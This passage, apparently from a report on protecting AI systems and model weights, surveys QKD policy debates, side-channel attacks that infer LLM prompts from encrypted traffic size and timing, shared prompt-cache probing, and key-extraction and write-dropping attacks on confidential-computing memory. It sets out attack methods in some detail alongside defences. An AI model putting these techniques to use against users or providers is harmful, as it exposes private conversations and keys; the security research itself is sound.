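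If the operator of the detectors announces false outcomes, Alice and Bob find disagreements when they compare a sample of their bits. If he measures each photon separately in the + basis, he learns the bits sent in that basis, but he can only guess whether photons sent in the × basis were opposite, so errors appear in that basis. Blinding the detectors doesn't help him because he already controls them, and the proof holds whatever he does with them.

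Researchers tested MDI-QKD soon after its invention in 2012. *The future of secure communications* (2025) describes early links over more than 80 km of fibre and a later network covering 200 square kilometres of a city. *Bell state measurements in quantum optics* (2025) cites a 2016 demonstration over 404 km.

Both photons have to reach Charles at the same time, so the key rate still falls in proportion to the fraction of light that gets through the whole fibre. In a variant called twin-field QKD, one photon arriving from either side is enough, and the rate falls with the square root of that fraction. Over 400 km of ordinary fibre, about one photon in 100 million gets through, and the square root of that fraction is one in 10,000. The two lasers must stay closely synchronised across the whole distance, which is difficult. The longest demonstration in the implementation-security review covered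 1,002 km, but its positive key rate was asymptotic, meaning it assumed an unlimited number of pulses.

Alice and Bob still have to trust their transmitters, which remain open to Trojan-horse light, laser seeding and damage. *From Fundamental Dynamics to Applied Cryptography* (2026), a thesis, develops MDI protocols with "fully passive" sources, which have no modulator for Eve to read. Instead, the random phases of several lasers determine the settings, and Alice measures which state she produced. According to the review, this extra measurement could also be open to attack, but MDI or twin-field QKD with well-isolated transmitters is already a practical solution.

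### Certifying the key with a Bell test

Device-independent QKD also does not require a model of the source. Alice and Bob each receive one of two entangled particles, whose measurement results can be more strongly correlated than any prearranged results could be. They test this with a game in which each gives their device a random input, 0 or 1, and the device outputs 0 or 1. They win if the outputs are equal, unless both inputs were 1, in which case the outputs must differ.

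Suppose the devices' answers were fixed in advance. To win whenever at most one question is 1, all four answers must be the same, but then the devices lose when both questions are 1. They can therefore win at most 75% of rounds, a limit called a Bell inequality. Devices that share entangled particles can win about 85%. A score above 75% shows that the answers were not fixed in advance, so Eve cannot hold a list of them. The proof uses the score to limit how much she can know, and it does not require Alice and Bob to know how the devices work.

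The devices must return an answer in every round. A device that returned no answer to certain questions could fake a perfect score with prepared answers to the rest. Alice and Bob can't tell these missing answers from ordinary photon loss, so even modest losses invalidate the test. Using atoms helps because a signal can confirm that two distant atoms are entangled before the game begins.

*Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (February 2026) reports positive asymptotic key rates through up to 100 km of fibre. At 11 km, the team also calculated the rate for a run of finite length. They produced 1.2 million entangled pairs in 624 hours and estimated that they could extract 0.112 secret bits from each. That amounts to about 134,000 bits in 26 days, or one bit every 17 seconds. A key of that length would encrypt only one 10 KB exchange with a model by one-time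 pad.

The proof still assumes that the laboratories don't leak the answers, that the questions are random, and that the ordinary channel is authenticated. The computers that process the key must also be trustworthy, because once the quantum part is over, the key is ordinary data that anyone with access can copy. A malicious manufacturer could design a device that passes the Bell test, stores the key and sends it out later. Researchers have proposed splitting the key among devices from different suppliers so that no single device holds all of it.

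### Relays that know the key

Loss in the fibre limits how far apart Alice and Bob can be. *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, gives a typical loss limit of 20 decibels, which corresponds to 100 km of perfect fibre. Joints and poor fibre shorten that distance. An ordinary amplifier can't extend it because it would disturb the photons as an eavesdropper does.

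A trusted relay in a longer network shares one key, *k*₁, with Alice and another, *k*₂, with Bob. It announces *k*₁ ⊕ *k*₂, and Bob XORs this with *k*₂ to get *k*₁. An outsider learns nothing from the announcement, but the relay holds both keys. A 2,000 km line with a relay every 100 km needs 19 of them, and an intruder in any one can read everything Alice and Bob encrypt with their key. ANSSI calls this a major regression, since TLS lets two computers agree on a key without exposing it to any machine in between.

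Satellites cover greater distances, but most are also trusted relays. Many are in range only briefly each day and work only in good weather. Quantum repeaters would pass on quantum states without having access to the key. They need quantum memories that store states for longer than current ones can, and researchers have yet to build a repeater that outperforms a direct fibre.

### Why the agencies prefer post-quantum cryptography

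The NSA will not support QKD for US national security systems unless developers overcome five limitations: the lack of authentication, the need for special equipment, the cost and insider risk of relays, the difficulty of validating devices, and denial of service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Quantum networking technologies* (August 2025) that it will not support QKD for government or military use. It advises other organisations not to rely on QKD alone, and its standard assessments do not count the use of QKD as evidence of security. In their *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, France's ANSSI and its German, Dutch and Swedish counterparts see a role for QKD only in a few niche cases.

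QKD needs authentication, which requires either post-quantum signatures or a secret that the two sides already share. An organisation that installs post-quantum signatures can also use a post-quantum key exchange, such as ML-KEM, instead of QKD. If the two sides already share a secret, symmetric encryption alone is enough, and ANSSI judges this about as secure as QKD with AES and much easier to deploy.

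Software can't provide QKD. Each site needs expensive optics and a suitable fibre, which rules out phones and laptops. ANSSI adds that spending on QKD should not reduce spending on defences against current attacks, the overwhelming majority of which don't exploit weaknesses in cryptography. The same applies to model weights, because a thief who has stolen an administrator's password doesn't need to tap the fibre.

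An attacker can easily deny service by disturbing the photons, which makes Alice and Bob discard the key. The four European agencies also found no standardised QKD protocol, no sufficiently complete security proof for a practical protocol, and no established method for evaluating physical attacks. They mention protocols in commercial use that lacked an adequate proof and later turned out to be insecure.

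### The researchers' reply

Renner and Wolf, who work on quantum cryptography at ETH Zurich, answer the NSA point by point. They say authentication requires a shared secret or a trusted third party, whatever the technology. Eve would gain nothing by breaking post-quantum signatures after a QKD session, and most of the hardware attacks above also work only during the session.

Renner and Wolf also think the agencies place too much confidence in mathematical assumptions. They cite the break of SIKE and the history of RSA, whose inventors calculated that factoring a 200-digit number would take a few billion years. In 2020 a team factored one with 250 digits. Renner and Wolf conclude that the risks of QKD protocols are better understood than those of post-quantum cryptography, although they accept that post-quantum implementations are currently better understood.

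They concede that dedicated hardware, relays, validation and denial of service are problems now. They expect cheaper optics and quantum repeaters to solve the hardware problem and most of the relay problem. They expect validation and denial of service to remain problems until large quantum computers exist and a quantum network connects them. They give no dates, so their reply supports research more than it supports buying QKD today. Their description of the protocols' risk as "perfectly understood" is also hard to reconcile with the gaps that Tupkary and colleagues later found in the proofs.

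For the interim, Renner and Wolf suggest combining QKD with post-quantum cryptography. Alice encrypts a message with a post-quantum scheme, then encrypts the result with a one-time pad made from QKD keys. To read the message, Eve would have to break the post-quantum scheme and also have exploited a flaw in the QKD equipment during the session. However, Alice and Bob still need all the special hardware and a key as long as the message.

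### What the British study found

British industry has disputed official advice before. In the Quantum Communications Hub's *Community Response to the NCSC 2020 Quantum Security Technologies White Paper* (2020), companies including BT, Toshiba and ID Quantique welcomed a change that they read as allowing QKD in industry and critical national infrastructure. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to study how people were using the technology. DSIT published the resulting *Quantum key distribution research report* in June 2026. The report is independent research, not government policy.

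Technopolis identified eight organisations using QKD in Britain and nine abroad, mostly in finance. All the uses it found were research, tests or pilots, typically with sample data or data whose loss would not seriously harm the business. It had trouble finding enough users to interview. Of the 38 people interviewed, 15 were academics, ten were suppliers of QKD and only six were users, so the interviews are better evidence of low use than of how well QKD works.

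The interviewees put QKD's range without trusted relays at about 30 km, well below ANSSI's 100 km for perfect fibre. Suppliers said that twin-field systems were reaching about 150 km. They also said that some customers value QKD because it detects tampering with a fibre, though it can't detect an intruder in the computers at either end. Bankers were less worried about recorded traffic than QKD's promoters might expect, because most transactions need protection only while they are in progress.

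Most interviewees expected QKD to serve as an extra layer alongside post-quantum cryptography, and many cybersecurity suppliers doubted that it would add enough to justify its cost. Technopolis describes three possible futures, in which QKD becomes part of hybrid systems, becomes a specialist product for a few valuable links, or is hardly adopted at all. It recommends that the government fund certification, support more trials and explain the options better to potential users.

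Interviewees considered fixed links between data centres one of the best uses for QKD, and moving weights between two of an AI company's own sites would be such a use. The users running trials said they would not extend QKD to their wider operations until a trusted outside body had certified the equipment.

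## What the size and timing of encrypted traffic reveal

A chatbot's model generates an answer one token at a time, computing each token from the text so far, so a long answer can take many seconds. Most services stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS encrypts each piece separately but does not hide its length. An observer on the network cannot read the pieces but can see their sizes, which track the lengths of the words, and their spacing, which tracks the time the model spent on them.

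This does not contradict the security proofs for TLS, whose definition of secrecy leaves out length and timing.

### From a sentence to a list of lengths

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed how much the sizes alone can give away. One of their examples is the sentence "I need more details about your rash." The programs that cut text into tokens normally attach each space to the word after it and keep punctuation separate:

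| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with leading space | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Size of message in bytes | 101 | 106 | 111 | 119 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 136 |

The bottom row shows the message sizes if every message repeats the whole answer so far, as the major services did at the time, and adds 100 bytes of formatting. Subtracting each size from the next gives the token lengths. An attacker can learn the size of the formatting by opening an account and looking at its traffic.

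"I want some answers about your trip." produces the same list, so the list does not determine the sentence. Weiss and colleagues counted at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so a sentence with one blank of each kind has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. But an assistant would rarely write most of them, and a language model can estimate which ones are likely.

The team trained two copies of T5, a language model suited to translation, to turn lengths into English. A length of 1 almost always means punctuation, so they used the 1s to split each list roughly into sentences. One copy reconstructed the opening sentence, and the other reconstructed each later sentence using the previous guess as context. They trained on about half a million answers from GPT-4. The choice of training text mattered a great deal because assistants open their answers in a few standard ways.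 A version trained on ordinary web text got the topic of only 5% of opening sentences.

On 10,000 test answers, the full attack identified the topic of the opening sentence correctly in 55% of cases and reproduced that sentence exactly in 14%. For whole answers, the figures were 38% and 0.3%. On traffic captured from OpenAI's and Microsoft's services, the success rate for opening sentences ranged from 18%, where the service sent tokens in pairs, to 53%.

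Weiss and colleagues counted a reconstruction as a success whenever a score of its similarity to the original exceeded 0.5, so some successes were only partly right. One said that alcohol harms sleep patterns, when the original answer was about liver function. An eavesdropper would have learned that somebody had asked about alcohol and health, but would have been wrong about the health problem.

### Whisper Leak

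A government that wants to know who is asking about a forbidden subject may not need to read the text. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could find such people from traffic alone. They chose one subject, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 ways of asking about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in random order with up to 11,716 unrelated Quora questions, each sent once. They inserted extra spaces at random to make every prompt unique, so that caching would not distort the timing.

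For each answer, they recorded the sizes of the TLS records and the time gaps between them. They trained three classifiers on this data: LightGBM (which combines many decision trees), an LSTM (a neural network for sequences), and a version of the language model BERT that treated sizes and gaps as words. They left 20 of the 100 phrasings out of training so that the classifiers would be tested on questions not in the training data.

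A classifier's recall is the share of money-laundering conversations it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm increases recall and usually reduces precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall, called AUPRC, is 100% for a perfect classifier. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but in their table only 13 reach 98%, and another four lie between 97% and 98%. Sizes carried most of the information. On Mistral Large, the LSTM scored 100.0% from sizes alone and 64.3% from gaps alone.

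An internet provider would see far more unrelated conversations than the experiment contained. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the precision for 10,000 unrelated conversations to each one about money laundering. Some of their results, using the best classifier for each model:

| Model and host | Tokens per message (estimate) | AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
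|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 1.0 | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
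| Nova Pro, Amazon | 1.0 | 77.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The attack's projected precision was 100% at 20% recall for seventeen models, and at 50% recall for eight. Google's Flash models sent about 55 tokens at a time and leaked little. Amazon's Nova Pro leaked even less, although it apparently sent single tokens, so batching alone cannot explain the low leakage.

The 100% figure is uncertain because it means only that a classifier raised no false alarms in a fairly small test. The tests probably contained about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of those collected, since one false alarm among that many would produce exactly the 10.5% in the table. A classifier with no false alarms in 2,340 conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as one in 780, at 95% confidence. At that rate, given a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering, a classifier with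 20% recall would find 20 of the 100 and also flag about 1,280 unrelated ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading.

Other factors favour the attacker. Accuracy was still rising with more data when one experiment reached 121,111 conversations, and a real observer could follow the same customer for months. The model's randomness setting made no significant difference.

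They also tested three defences. For random padding, they recorded new traffic from Microsoft's service with the padding on and off. They simulated the other two on existing recordings:

| Defence | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | extra bytes in every message |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | text appears in jumps |
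| Dummy packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | typically 2 to 3 times the traffic |

All three rows are for GPT-4o mini, which McDonald and Bar Or chose because it was very exposed and unusually hard to protect. For most other models they tested, batches of five or more removed most of the risk. Dummy packets reduced what the sizes revealed about Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1%, but made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

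A fall of five points can matter a lot when the conversations of interest are rare. Microsoft's copy of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% in the main experiment, close to the padded result, but its projected precision at 20% recall was only 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or think the risk left after padding is probably not practical with current techniques, though better ones could change that.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft added a field of random length to each streamed message, as Cloudflare had done after the token-length attack. Other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

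### Reconstructing conversations and recognising tasks

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, claim to recover about 70% of the information in a conversation, including the prompt, despite the padding and batching then in use. Their attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and builds a library of conversations with the traffic each one caused. The attack then works in a loop:

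1. Look up the recordings most similar to the victim's traffic.
2. Have a language model write an answer that resembles them and also fits the observed sizes.
3. Have another model guess the prompt that would have led to this answer.
4. Use the guesses to refine the search and repeat.

The experiments used medical and legal applications, where conversations resemble one another, which helps the attacker. A reconstruction also counted as successful at 50% similarity in meaning. Still, medical and legal conversations are the ones that most need protection. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a model and found full defences in only one. A company that builds its application on somebody else's model often cannot change how it streams answers.

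AI agents also produce recognisable traffic because they call a model repeatedly as they work. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, had teams of two to five agents carry out ten types of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier identified the type of task from the traffic between the agents and their model with up to 90.7% accuracy, and watching a single agent was enough to detect it. In separate tests on ordinary chats, the researchers identified which of ten models was in use with 97.7% accuracy, and which of six categories a prompt belonged to with 76.7% accuracy.

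The researchers ran these models on their own server, without a commercial provider's defences. The classifier only had to choose from a short list of possibilities it had already seen. On the open internet, most traffic would match nothing on the list.

### Speculative decoding

Generating tokens one by one leaves much of a processor idle, so providers use several shortcuts whose speed depends on the text. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single step, which takes far less time than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. The small model then drafts again from there. Text therefore arrives faster, and in bursts, when it is easy to predict.

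In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), Carlini and Nasr found signs of such shortcuts in commercial models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions at the same speed, but the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy ones. From timing gaps alone, they could tell with 94.7% accuracy whether a customer had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones.

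With Claude 3 Opus, the same test was at first only 60% accurate, because the service sometimes put several tokens into one packet, which obscured their timing. But each token had its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the number of tokens in a packet could be inferred from its size. Correcting for this raised the accuracy to 100%.

Carlini and Nasr also ran a test on the ChatGPT website that was more realistic than choosing between two known prompts. Using the timing and sizes of encrypted traffic, they distinguished medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time and picked the right language out of ten about half the time.

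An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can learn much more. Suppose the prompt contains a secret number, and the attacker appends a question about whether its first digit is 7. The attacker words the question so awkwardly that the small model always answers "no", while the large model usually answers correctly. If the digit is not 7, the two models agree and the next token follows quickly. If it is 7, the large model rejects the draft and the next token comes late, so the attacker can infer the answer from the delay without seeing it.

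Carlini and Nasr found wordings that revealed one digit of a number about 97% of the time on models they ran themselves, and an attacker could repeat the procedure for the other digits. They suggest this could happen, for example, when the maker of a research tool controls the instructions the tool sends to a model but the user's own text stays on the user's device.

Packet sizes can reveal the same pattern, because a step that produces four tokens sends a larger packet than a step that produces one. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested this with 50 medical questions on a server running vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. They identified the question 77.6% of the time when the model's randomness was set low and 24% when it was set high, compared with 2% for random guessing. Attackers who trained on substitutes for the real questions,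 such as questions about the 50 most common diseases, still recovered the disease or symptom in 20% to 40% of cases. Padding every token to the same length does not hide the pattern, because the number of tokens in each packet still varies.

A provider can turn speculative decoding off, though this slows answers. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes a leak that would remain. The model still produces tokens one at a time, so the total time roughly shows the answer's length in tokens. For example, a translation may need more tokens in one language than in another, so the duration can hint at the language.

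### Prompt caches shared between customers

A model processes the whole prompt before it answers, producing intermediate results for every token. A server can cache these results and reuse them for any later prompt that begins with the same text, so that the later answer starts sooner. If all customers share the cache, one customer can send a text, notice that the answer starts quickly, and infer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An attacker needs only an account and doesn't have to watch anybody's network traffic.

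Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used another account to send a prompt whose first 95% was the same. They compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. A test cost less than nine dollars.

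Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within a customer's organisation, as OpenAI had documented, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku did the same.

After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its shared cache before the paper appeared. The test also showed that OpenAI's search model processes text strictly from left to right, which OpenAI had not published. Results for a shared beginning can be reused only if a model works this way.

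Gu and colleagues could not extract an unknown prompt word by word. They could not reliably detect whether the cache matched one additional token, and each guess they sent was itself cached, which spoiled repeat measurements. The signal was also weaker for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens. The danger is greater for a standard form in which only a name or a diagnosis is unknown, because the attacker has few candidates to test.

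Giving each organisation its own cache protects customers only if the provider can tell the organisations apart. A gateway such as OpenRouter forwards many customers' prompts to a provider using the gateway's own credentials. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) raises the possibility that these customers therefore all share one cache.

### What an observer cannot learn

None of these attacks recovers an encryption key or decrypts a record. The observer infers the text from the size and timing of the traffic and can't confirm a guess from the ciphertext. A long document that a customer uploads normally travels as a single request rather than token by token, so its traffic shows little more than its length. Model weights don't travel over the inference channel, and the observer learns at most which model is running, not what its weights are.

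The attacks also require an observer to be on the victim's network path, know which service the victim is using, and have trained a classifier on that service. That classifier can go out of date. Carlini and Nasr's classifier for GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Their classifiers for Claude worked throughout the month.

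Moving the model into a TEE does not stop these leaks, because the same packets still cross the network. The machine's operator can see more than a network observer can, including which memory addresses a program uses.

### The cost of hiding size and time

Random padding and random delays add noise, which an observer can partly remove by averaging. If the delays are independent, averaging 400 gaps reduces the timing noise twentyfold. McDonald and Bar Or therefore describe random padding and delays as adding less overhead than sending packets of equal size at fixed times, but giving weaker protection.

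Wei and colleagues tested three defences against speculation leaks and measured how much data each added. Combining the tokens from several steps into one packet reduced the attack's accuracy by up to 50% without adding data. Random padding reduced it by 70% and made the payload up to 8.7 times larger. Padding every packet to one fixed size reduced it by 98%, but the payload grew 230-fold. The original payload was probably one or two tokens of text, so each padded packet would still be only one or two kilobytes.

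Batching adds delay rather than extra data. At 50 tokens a second, the first token in a batch of five waits 80 milliseconds for the other four, which a reader would barely notice. A batch of 55 tokens takes more than a second to fill.

Only constant-rate traffic removes the dependence on content. The server sends a message of fixed size at fixed intervals. If a token is ready early, it waits for the next message, and if no token is ready, the server sends an empty message. Carlini and Nasr calculated the cost from GPT-4o's response times:

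| Interval between messages | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 50% to 300% | almost none |
| 80 milliseconds | under 10% | 4 to 13 milliseconds |

Similar defences have a poor reputation elsewhere. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites a 78% increase in latency and a 135% bandwidth overhead for Tamaraw, a strong defence tested on the anonymity network Tor. Language model traffic is easier to protect because tokens arrive at a fairly even pace. A constant-rate stream of one 1 KB message every 80 milliseconds would use about 100 kilobits a second, less than a typical music stream. At one token per message, it would carry only 12.5 tokens a second, so a provider with a faster model would have to put several tokens in each message or send messages more often.

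A constant-rate stream still ends when the answer does, so its duration reveals the number of tokens. To hide that, the server would have to keep sending empty messages until a standard time had passed. A short answer would then use as much bandwidth as a long one, though the customer wouldn't have to wait any longer to read it.

For prompt caches, Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. This stops one customer from detecting another's prompts, and they expect it to preserve most of the speed gain, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. *Mirage* (2026) instead proposes keeping a shared cache and holding back each answer until at least the 97th percentile of the normal waiting time for uncached prompts. Cached prompts and about 97% of uncached ones then start after the same delay. The system delays every token by the same amount, because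 if it held back only the first, the next ones would pile up and arrive in a burst that revealed the cached prompt. The provider still saves computation, but customers lose the faster start, and nearly all of them wait as long as the slowest few per cent used to. Less demanding versions that only imitated the usual spread of waiting times left differences that an attacker could exploit.

A customer who does not want to rely on the provider's defences can often turn streaming off. The whole answer then arrives at once, so an observer sees one size and one delay instead of hundreds. At 50 tokens a second, the customer would wait ten seconds before seeing any of a 500-token answer.

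## Protected processors: memory encryption and the attacks on it

Padding and constant-rate traffic hide a conversation from an observer on the network, but the company that runs the machine can still read its memory while the model is answering. A confidential virtual machine is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and restricts the hypervisor, the program that runs all the virtual machines on a server and could otherwise read their memory. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

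### The path of the weights

Suppose the owner of the reference weight file rents a protected server from a cloud company. The terabyte then passes through four places:

1. On the disk, the file is AES-GCM ciphertext. A key broker checks the machine's attestation and sends the 32-byte data key into the virtual machine.
2. A program in the virtual machine decrypts the file piece by piece. Whenever data leaves the processor chip for a memory module, the memory controller encrypts it with a key that serves only this virtual machine. The hardware generates that key, and no ordinary software can read it, including the owner's.
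3. The graphics processor (GPU) does not have the memory key. The driver in the virtual machine therefore agrees on a session key with the GPU, encrypts each piece again and leaves it in a buffer that the hypervisor can see. The GPU fetches the piece and decrypts it.
4. The weights end up in the GPU's own memory and stay there while the model runs.

In the fourth step, data in the H100's GPU memory is not encrypted, according to NVIDIA's description of the design, though some accounts say it is. The chip protects this memory by access control, refusing requests from the host and other devices. NVIDIA also relies on the memory being in the same package as the processor, with no socket between them where someone could fit an interposer. Accounts may differ because NVIDIA does encrypt the transfer in step 3. A model spread over sixteen GPUs also sends data between GPUs, over links that NVIDIA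 began to encrypt with its next generation, Blackwell.

According to *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), a customer of SEV-SNP still has to trust the hardware, its microcode (the low-level instructions inside the processor), the firmware of a small security co-processor, and the software that the customer puts into the virtual machine. The hypervisor is untrusted, and so is the UEFI (the firmware that starts the machine, often still called the BIOS). Intel also treats the UEFI as untrusted.

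### How much it slows a model down

Most of the slowdown comes from the link between the processor and the GPU, but a language model makes little use of it. The weights cross the link once, and each request after that transfers only a few kilobytes. NVIDIA reported in 2023 that the encrypted link carried about 4 GB a second, limited by how fast the main processor could encrypt. At that speed, the reference file takes about four minutes to load.

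In 2024, Zhu and colleagues at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, measured how much protection slows language models on the H100. Most typical queries slowed by less than 7%, and the slowdown nearly disappeared for large models and long texts.

Encryption reduces throughput much more if the GPU has to keep swapping data with main memory. In *PipeLLM* (2024), Tan and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 52.8% for a model with 30 billion parameters and 88.2% for one with 66 billion. Their system predicts which data the GPU will need and encrypts it in advance, which brought the loss below 20%.

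### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Confidentiality, integrity and freshness are separate guarantees for memory, as they are for stored files. Freshness means the processor reads back the value it last wrote. If an attacker puts an old ciphertext back at its original address, it passes an integrity check but is not fresh.

Server processors encrypt memory in a way that falls well short of AES-GCM. Intel uses a mode called AES-XTS. For each 16-byte block of plaintext *P*, the memory controller computes a secret value *T* from the block's address and stores

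*C* = AES(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*.

The same plaintext gives different ciphertexts at two addresses, because *T* differs, but always gives the same ciphertext at a single address. The encryption is therefore deterministic, so it fails the chosen-plaintext contest.

A nonce would prevent this, but the processor would have to store one for every 64-byte line, the unit in which it reads and writes memory. A nonce and tag together take 28 bytes, which was negligible for each 1 MB piece of the stored reference file but would add about 437 GB if every line needed them.

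Ensuring freshness adds even more overhead. If each line has a counter that goes up with every write, an attacker could restore the old counter together with the old line, so the counters need protection too. The usual solution is a tree in which eight counters fill one line, that line gets its own counter, and so on up to a last counter inside the chip, where the attacker can't reach it. This tree needs 8 levels for 512 MB of memory and 12 for a terabyte, and in the worst case the processor must check every level to verify one line.

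Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers, SGX, gave stronger protection to a small area of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes Intel's switch to deterministic encryption as a step back, made to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The reference file would not fit in 512 MB.

For integrity, both vendors rely mainly on controlling access. AMD keeps a reverse map table in memory that records who owns each 4 KB page and what they may do with it. The hardware checks this table on every access, so a hypervisor that tries to write to a customer's page gets an error. The table does not stop someone from changing the ciphertext on the wires. The altered block then decrypts to random-looking bytes, and the hardware does not detect the change.

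TDX offers two modes of memory integrity. The default, logical integrity, marks which memory belongs to protected virtual machines. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds an authentication code to each memory line. Neither mode provides freshness, meaning that neither can detect when an attacker replaces the contents of memory with an older valid copy.

### Recovering keys by watching the memory

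In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues showed what an outsider can learn from deterministic encryption by passively recording the encrypted traffic between a processor and one memory module. They built the recording device, an interposer for DDR5 (the type of memory in current servers), from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

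The recording is most useful when the program handles a value from a small set. The attacker builds a dictionary of how each possible value looks when encrypted, then looks up each ciphertext as it appears. Digital signatures are a good target. To sign a message with an elliptic curve, a program picks a single-use random number *k* and computes the point [*k*]*G*. For speed, it prepares a table of small multiples of *G*, then works through *k* a few bits at a time, fetching the matching entry for each group. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups. An attacker who can tell which entry the program fetched each time can reconstruct *k*.

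The rest is algebra. The signature contains a number *r*, which comes from [*k*]*G*, and a second number

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*),

where *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key, and all arithmetic is modulo a known prime. The attacker knows everything except *d* and solves for it:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹.

The attack needs only one signature. Constant-time code doesn't prevent it, because such code keeps only the instructions and memory addresses the same for every secret. The values still differ, and deterministic encryption turns different values into visibly different ciphertexts.

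With this method, Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's status check rated fully up to date. A thief with that key can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to these processors that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the signals on the wires. They also took an application's private key directly from a protected program, so protecting only the attestation keys better would not solve the problem.

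The attack does not read weights directly, because a 16-byte block of the reference file holds sixteen weights and could have any of 2¹²⁸ contents, too many for a dictionary. An observer can still see which blocks change when a program loads a new version at the same addresses, and anyone who knows the likely contents of a few important blocks could check a guess.

The attacker also has to control the operating system to steer the victim's data to the module being watched. The operator already has that control. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the whole attack takes three minutes, including fitting the hardware. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update can change how its current processors encrypt memory, so machines that are vulnerable now will remain vulnerable.

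### Making writes disappear

TEE.fail only reads memory traffic, whereas an active interposer interferes with the memory and so attacks integrity and freshness. The first cheap active interposers worked only on DDR4, the older type of memory. In the Battering RAM attack (The Hacker News, 2025), a small board first passes every signal through unchanged, then later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker chooses. This redirection does not work on DDR5, which sends its commands in a different format.

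*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another approach. An interposer makes a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old ciphertext stays in place and decrypts correctly when the processor reads it. The parts cost $159 per device, not counting labour and development. The interposer takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which made that attack easier to notice.

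Losing a write can do great damage. Imagine a program that numbers its AES-GCM messages from a counter in memory. If the update to the counter disappears, the program repeats a nonce, which breaks AES-GCM. (This is an illustration of the principle, not one of the team's experiments.)

The main target was the page tables of TDX, which determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach. Trusted firmware from Intel manages these tables and keeps them encrypted. The firmware first fills each new table with empty entries. If those writes never reach memory, the table keeps the memory's previous contents, which the attacker has prepared. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server.

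How far this goes depends on the integrity mode:

| Result on Intel TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Read another virtual machine's memory | shown | not shown |
| Switch another virtual machine into debug mode | shown | not shown |
| Forge the startup record of the attacker's own virtual machine | shown | shown |

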